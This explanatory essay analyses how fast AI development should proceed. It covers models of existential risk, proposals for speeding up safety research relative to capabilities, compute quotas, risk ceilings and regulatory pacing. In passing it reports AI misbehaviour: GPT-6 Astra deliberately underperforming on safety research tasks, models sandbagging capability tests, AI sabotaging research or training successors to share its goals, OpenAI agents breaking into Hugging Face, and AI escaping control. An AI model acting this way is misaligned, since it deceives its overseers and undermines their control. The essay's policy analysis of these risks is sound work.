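If X is the total danger added up over time, the probability of survival is e^(−X). Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time people spend at each level of technology, and so halves X. If technology stopped advancing, the danger would continue forever. Even at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 63 percent.

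Growth also makes societies richer, so they can afford to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that danger per month can then rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. In one simulation with well-chosen policy, the probability of long-term survival is about 65 percent, and jumping ahead ten years raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

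Danger per step leads to a different result. Leaving out policy, the total is proportional to:

∫ A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

The exponent α describes how danger changes as technology advances, and ζ describes how danger changes with the speed of that advance. If ζ is 1, each step is equally dangerous at any speed, so going faster brings the same total danger sooner. Going faster lowers the total danger if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

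A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of danger combine. The danger ends once AI has advanced ten steps, and each month until then adds 0.005 to the total. Each step also adds danger. In one version, a step adds 0.01 at any speed (ζ = 1). In the other, the amount is proportional to speed (ζ = 2) and equals 0.01 when a step takes two months.

| Time for ten steps | Danger from waiting | Total if steps are equally dangerous at any speed | Total if faster steps are more dangerous |
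|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 20 months | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 months | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 months | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.425 |

If speed doesn't affect the danger of each step, faster is always safer. If it does, the safest pace is ten steps in 20 months, with an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking the ten steps in 5 months raises the chance to 35 percent. Going very slowly is also dangerous because the danger from waiting keeps growing.

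The parts of safety work that take calendar time are a reason to expect ζ to be above 1 for AI. If people need two months to observe one model and review the next, a company that releases a model every month knows less at each release than it would if it waited.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of this problem. Their result for danger per month applies only if everything that affects the danger speeds up equally. Suppose the danger is A multiplied by x, where A is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)^(−2) falls as policies and safety tools improve with calendar time, t, however fast technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total danger over all time is 2, and civilization has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

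Good policy makes acceleration safer in their model, partly because one precaution can cover several risky experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people from every laboratory in the area. They acknowledge that this doesn't apply to precautions each laboratory needs separately. AI models mostly need separate reviews, because a careful assessment of one is only limited evidence about the next. Their result also depends on governments choosing policies optimally, and a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it.

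In the abstract of the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1). This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one against taking an extra year over a particular step in AI.

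Suppose advanced AI would end all other existential dangers, which together pose a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present. Delaying advanced AI by a year then lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. If advanced AI carries a 10 percent risk, the delay improves the overall odds if it lowers that risk below about 9.9 percent. If existing AI systems already pose a large danger each month, the delay has to reduce the risk from advanced AI by more than this to improve the odds.

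Delay also harms people alive now, some of whom could die before AI produces a treatment that would have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only these people's interests and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he expects safety research to advance fastest soon after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system.

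Soares doubts much time would be left at that point, because other developers would make the same discoveries or obtain them through leaks. He also thinks the long chains of alignment work have to start well before then. Fast AI researchers could make up some of the time lost to a late start. In a four-month pause, AI running at 30 times human speed could do ten years' worth of thinking, but human reviewers and lawmakers would still have only four months.

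## Ways to speed up safety research relative to capabilities

Developers and governments can try to speed up safety research, slow down capabilities research, or do both. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes these options using two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI supplies more research labor, which companies use to build better AI. In the safety loop, people take AI that is already safe enough to use, apply it to making more capable AI safe, and then repeat the process with the more capable AI. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

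Besides speeding up safety research, AI could help people judge how dangerous a system is, defend computers against AI that has escaped control, and check whether companies or countries are keeping an agreement to slow AI development.

Critics doubt that the safety loop runs as easily as the capabilities loop, partly because safety discoveries don't enlarge the AI workforce as better algorithms do. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, go further. As Carlsmith understands their view, AI won't be both safe and useful for alignment research until people make radical progress on alignment themselves, and they may need enhanced minds to make it. That would probably require a long pause in AI development.

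Carlsmith thinks the best time to slow down is a "sweet spot" when AI can greatly improve safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. An earlier slowdown would benefit less from AI labor, and a later one would rely on systems that could already take over. But he acknowledges that if the plan is to race first and slow down at the last moment, people may doubt that anyone will slow down. Slowing down early could also give people practice and make later slowdowns easier.

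### Benchmarks for safety research

AI companies measure how well their models do capabilities research and train them to do it better. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark that would encourage them to do the same for safety research. The November 2026 post reports no finished benchmark or test results.

The benchmark would consist of tasks with scores that are easy to check, such as making a model harder to trick into harmful behavior or predicting a network's behavior from its weights. A few small benchmarks already cover parts of safety research, and at least two small companies specialize in such tasks. frmsaul hopes that a well-known ranking would make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build the best safety research assistant.

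The benchmark might also reveal models that deliberately underperform. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. If a model did well on capabilities tasks but much worse on safety tasks that need the same skills, its developer would have reason to investigate.

A benchmark can be useful without anyone enforcing a boundary between safety and capabilities research, but it can speed up only work that can be scored. Suppose half of safety research can be scored, and AI does that half three times as fast without affecting the rest. The whole field then runs 1.5 times as fast. If training on the benchmark lets AI do the scored half ten times as fast, the field runs 1.8 times as fast, an improvement of only a fifth.

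Some of the training would probably also help capabilities research. frmsaul expects this effect to be small because companies already put so much money and talent into capabilities. A larger worry is that a flawed benchmark would speed up work toward the wrong goal.

### Giving safety researchers new models first

Giving safety researchers access to each new model before capabilities researchers would let AI speed up safety work first. Anthropic has a rule that could have this effect. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the company waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. As described, the rule doesn't restrict safety research, so safety teams could use the model during those two weeks.

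A two-week head start with a new model is a small advantage for safety researchers. If the model makes them one and a half times as fast as the old one did, they gain seven days' worth of extra work per model. A nine-month head start would gain them four and a half months' worth.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of tentative proposals for US regulation, suggests allowing companies to use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Ideally, the rule would exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but AI Futures Project would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

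Without an exemption, the rule could slow safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose older models supply half as much research labor in both fields, and labor has a weight of 0.55 in capabilities research and 0.85 in safety research, as in the earlier examples. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, capabilities research would fall to 68 percent of its pace and safety research to 55 percent, because safety research depends more on labor.

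With an exemption, auditors have to decide what each AI agent is working on, which is difficult when the same experiment can serve both fields. The exemption also creates a safety risk, because one purpose of the nine-month delay is to postpone the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Safety researchers with early access would be relying on a new model when people know least about it.

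### Reserving compute for safety

AI Futures Project also suggests requiring AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research. By comparison, Anthropic's estimate for July was 6 percent of its research compute, which is only part of its total compute.

The proposal mostly removes the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Companies would publish the results and code of everything they run on the safety compute, with a few approved exceptions, for example to protect details of a model's design. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for work that its competitors could use for free. Auditors would have full access to the records and would mainly check that the company had published what it should.

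The drawback is that companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so researchers would learn less about real products from those experiments. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and adjust the publication rules before raising the share to 25 percent. Starting low also limits the harm if companies use the whole share for capabilities research.

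The formulas in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* give a rough idea of the effect. Raising safety's share of compute from the usual 5 percent to 25 percent makes safety research about 1.6 times as fast. AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, so capabilities research would in effect have 10 percent instead of 50. At a given level of AI and total compute, this cuts its pace to 45 percent of what it would otherwise be. Safety research becomes 3.6 times as fast relative to capabilities research, mostly because capabilities research slows.

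These figures assume that publication doesn't make the safety work less useful. Nobody has tested the full proposal, and AI Futures Project recommends trying a safety share of 5 to 20 percent first. OpenAI reportedly never came close to meeting its own pledge of 20 percent, which is a reason to have outsiders check whether such commitments are met.

### Training models in the skills alignment needs

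Developers could also train models to be better at the skills whose shortage holds back alignment research, such as philosophical reasoning and judging arguments that no experiment can test. Models might then do good alignment research before their general capabilities made them very dangerous. In 2026 safety researchers debated whether such training would mainly help alignment.

Opponents argue that capabilities research needs many of the same skills that AI lacks. AI is bad at messy conceptual problems in both fields, and training it for one purpose can improve its performance elsewhere. For example, models trained on logic puzzles have improved at unrelated mathematics. Asking models to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers and later helped inspire reasoning models. Even if a company kept its data private, other developers could reuse a successful technique.

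Supporters reply that training a model on one kind of task usually doesn't improve its other skills much. A model could learn a rare language without getting much better at mathematics, and the same may be true of philosophy. They would rather collect specialized data, such as recorded discussions between philosophers, than invent general training techniques. Companies also already work hard to train models for AI research, so a small outside effort would add little to capabilities. Some supporters worry more about skills that companies don't otherwise train, such as finding weaknesses in the controls meant to contain AI.

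Opponents also doubt that models' lack of skill is the main obstacle, because people can't hand alignment research to a model they don't trust, however good it is at philosophy. Supporters answer that current models are trustworthy enough for much of the work, and that models have already become more useful for alignment experiments as they have improved.

Such training can speed up safety research more than capabilities research and still leave safety methods late. In the earlier example, speed-ups of 3 for capabilities and 2 for safety make the safety methods six months late. If training raises these factors to 3.1 and 2.6, the methods and the dangerous system both arrive after about 23 months. If it raises them to 3.3 and 2.6, the methods are still more than a month late, and lawmakers have two months less before the dangerous system arrives than they would without the training.

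The case for this proposal therefore depends on how broadly the skills generalize. Before publishing the method, developers could measure this privately by training a model on conceptual alignment problems and testing it on both alignment and capabilities research. Until someone gets a clear result, collecting narrow data seems safer than developing a general technique.

### Limiting what a public model will help with

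Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 less helpful with frontier AI development. Limits like this could slow capabilities research at other companies while leaving safety researchers with a useful model.

The limits do little about capabilities research inside Anthropic, where staff can use unreleased models. Competitors can also use their own models or someone else's. The limits could therefore help Anthropic keep its lead without much effect on how fast the leading companies advance.

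The limits don't seem to rule out all help with AI development, since Fable 5 sped up work on a training script in METR's pilot study. But it isn't clear whether the limits applied to that study, and a small training script may not count as frontier development.

It can be hard to tell whether a request is for safety or capabilities research. A researcher who asks for help training a deceptive model may be studying deception, and one who wants to make training cheaper may need the savings to run more safety experiments. Strict limits on what the AI helps with would block some of this work, while loose ones would let capabilities researchers get help by describing their projects as safety research. A company could give known safety researchers fuller access, but independent researchers and small groups might find it harder to qualify.

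### Slowing capabilities research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once thought a slowdown made little sense because AI was too weak for researchers to learn much from it about aligning stronger systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that current models are now useful to study, and that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment. His reasons for slowing down now are that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

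Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes that US legislation include five elements, which Stanton describes:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally
- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block dangerous training or releases
- evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee
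- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

One possible speed limit is a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable model to help improve future frontier models. This would speed up safety research relative to capabilities research if safety researchers could use the model in the meantime. Testing and risk assessments could also slow capabilities research while increasing demand for safety work.

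Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Stanton reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

For an immediate slowdown, AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. This is easy to describe and check, but it takes compute away from safety research too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research falls to half its usual pace during such a pause. If the compute normally used for capabilities went to safety instead, safety research would run 2.2 times as fast, but auditors would again have to distinguish it from capabilities research.

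Limits on measured capability avoid some of this problem, because auditors can test models without having to classify the research that produced them. Companies could cheat by making a model perform badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and checking whether its scores jump.

The project's preferred long-term rule is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would keep it below a limit such as 1 percent a month. Companies could meet the limit by using safer methods or by slowing down. Even at that limit, if three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be about 42 percent.

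A ceiling also depends on judgments that companies will try to influence. Compute shares are easier to check, but a constant share causes most of its slowdown while AI is still fairly weak. AI Futures Project would prefer more of the delay to come later, when fast progress is more dangerous and AI can do more useful safety work.

### Who benefits from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

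Some of the proposals could protect incumbents even if their supporters are sincere. If every company may use only 5 percent of its compute for capabilities research, a company with ten times its rival's compute can still use ten times as much for that research, and the rival can no longer catch up by devoting a larger share. Large companies can also more easily afford risk assessments and embedded evaluators. Exempting companies below a capability threshold would spare the small ones but not the rivals closest to catching up.

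This is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, and Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise says that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. The objection also favors simple rules that apply to every frontier company, because subjective risk assessments would make it easier for a government to punish a company it disliked. It doesn't show that a slowdown would fail to reduce risk.

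A slowdown in the United States could also let China catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take about a year if US progress stopped. Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms, so they would slow down somewhat too. Amodei wants to combine domestic limits with strict controls on chip exports and better security against theft.

### When a risk ceiling and a deadline conflict

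A government may want to promise both that monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that the slowdown won't cost the country its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that it can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. In simplified form, the time needed is at least:

T ≥ ln(h/c) / (a · m)

Here h is the monthly danger from the final model without any safety research, c is the ceiling, and m is the fastest rate at which safety research can reduce danger if its productivity matches the estimate. The real productivity of safety research divided by that estimate is a.

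In Gan's scenario, the final model's danger is about 57 times the ceiling, and m is 0.236 a month. If a is 1, safety research needs at least ln(57) / 0.236 ≈ 17 months, even with all the company's compute. The usual 18-month takeoff period plus 12 months of allowed delay gives it 30 months, which is too short if a is below 0.57.

The company needs enough time for safety research, but it also has to develop the new models. Gan proposes that the company put all its compute into safety research first and then resume development at the original pace. Compute quadruples in a year, so after a 12-month delay the company needs only 12.5 percent of its compute for capabilities research, instead of 50 percent, and can use the rest for safety.

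| Lowest productivity the government must allow for | Can it keep both promises? | Customers' loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13 percent of services |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1 percent of services |

At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money.

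The plan also assumes that safety knowledge from early models keeps protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge stops working as AI improves, the plan works only if productivity is above 1. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government can't yet know whether it could keep both promises.

Rules that fix compute shares set the amount of delay in advance, but the resulting danger is uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, the compute shares Gan tested raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. Restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes when AI is most dangerous.

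A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Early models pose little danger, and compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This benefit could disappear if faster steps are themselves more dangerous.
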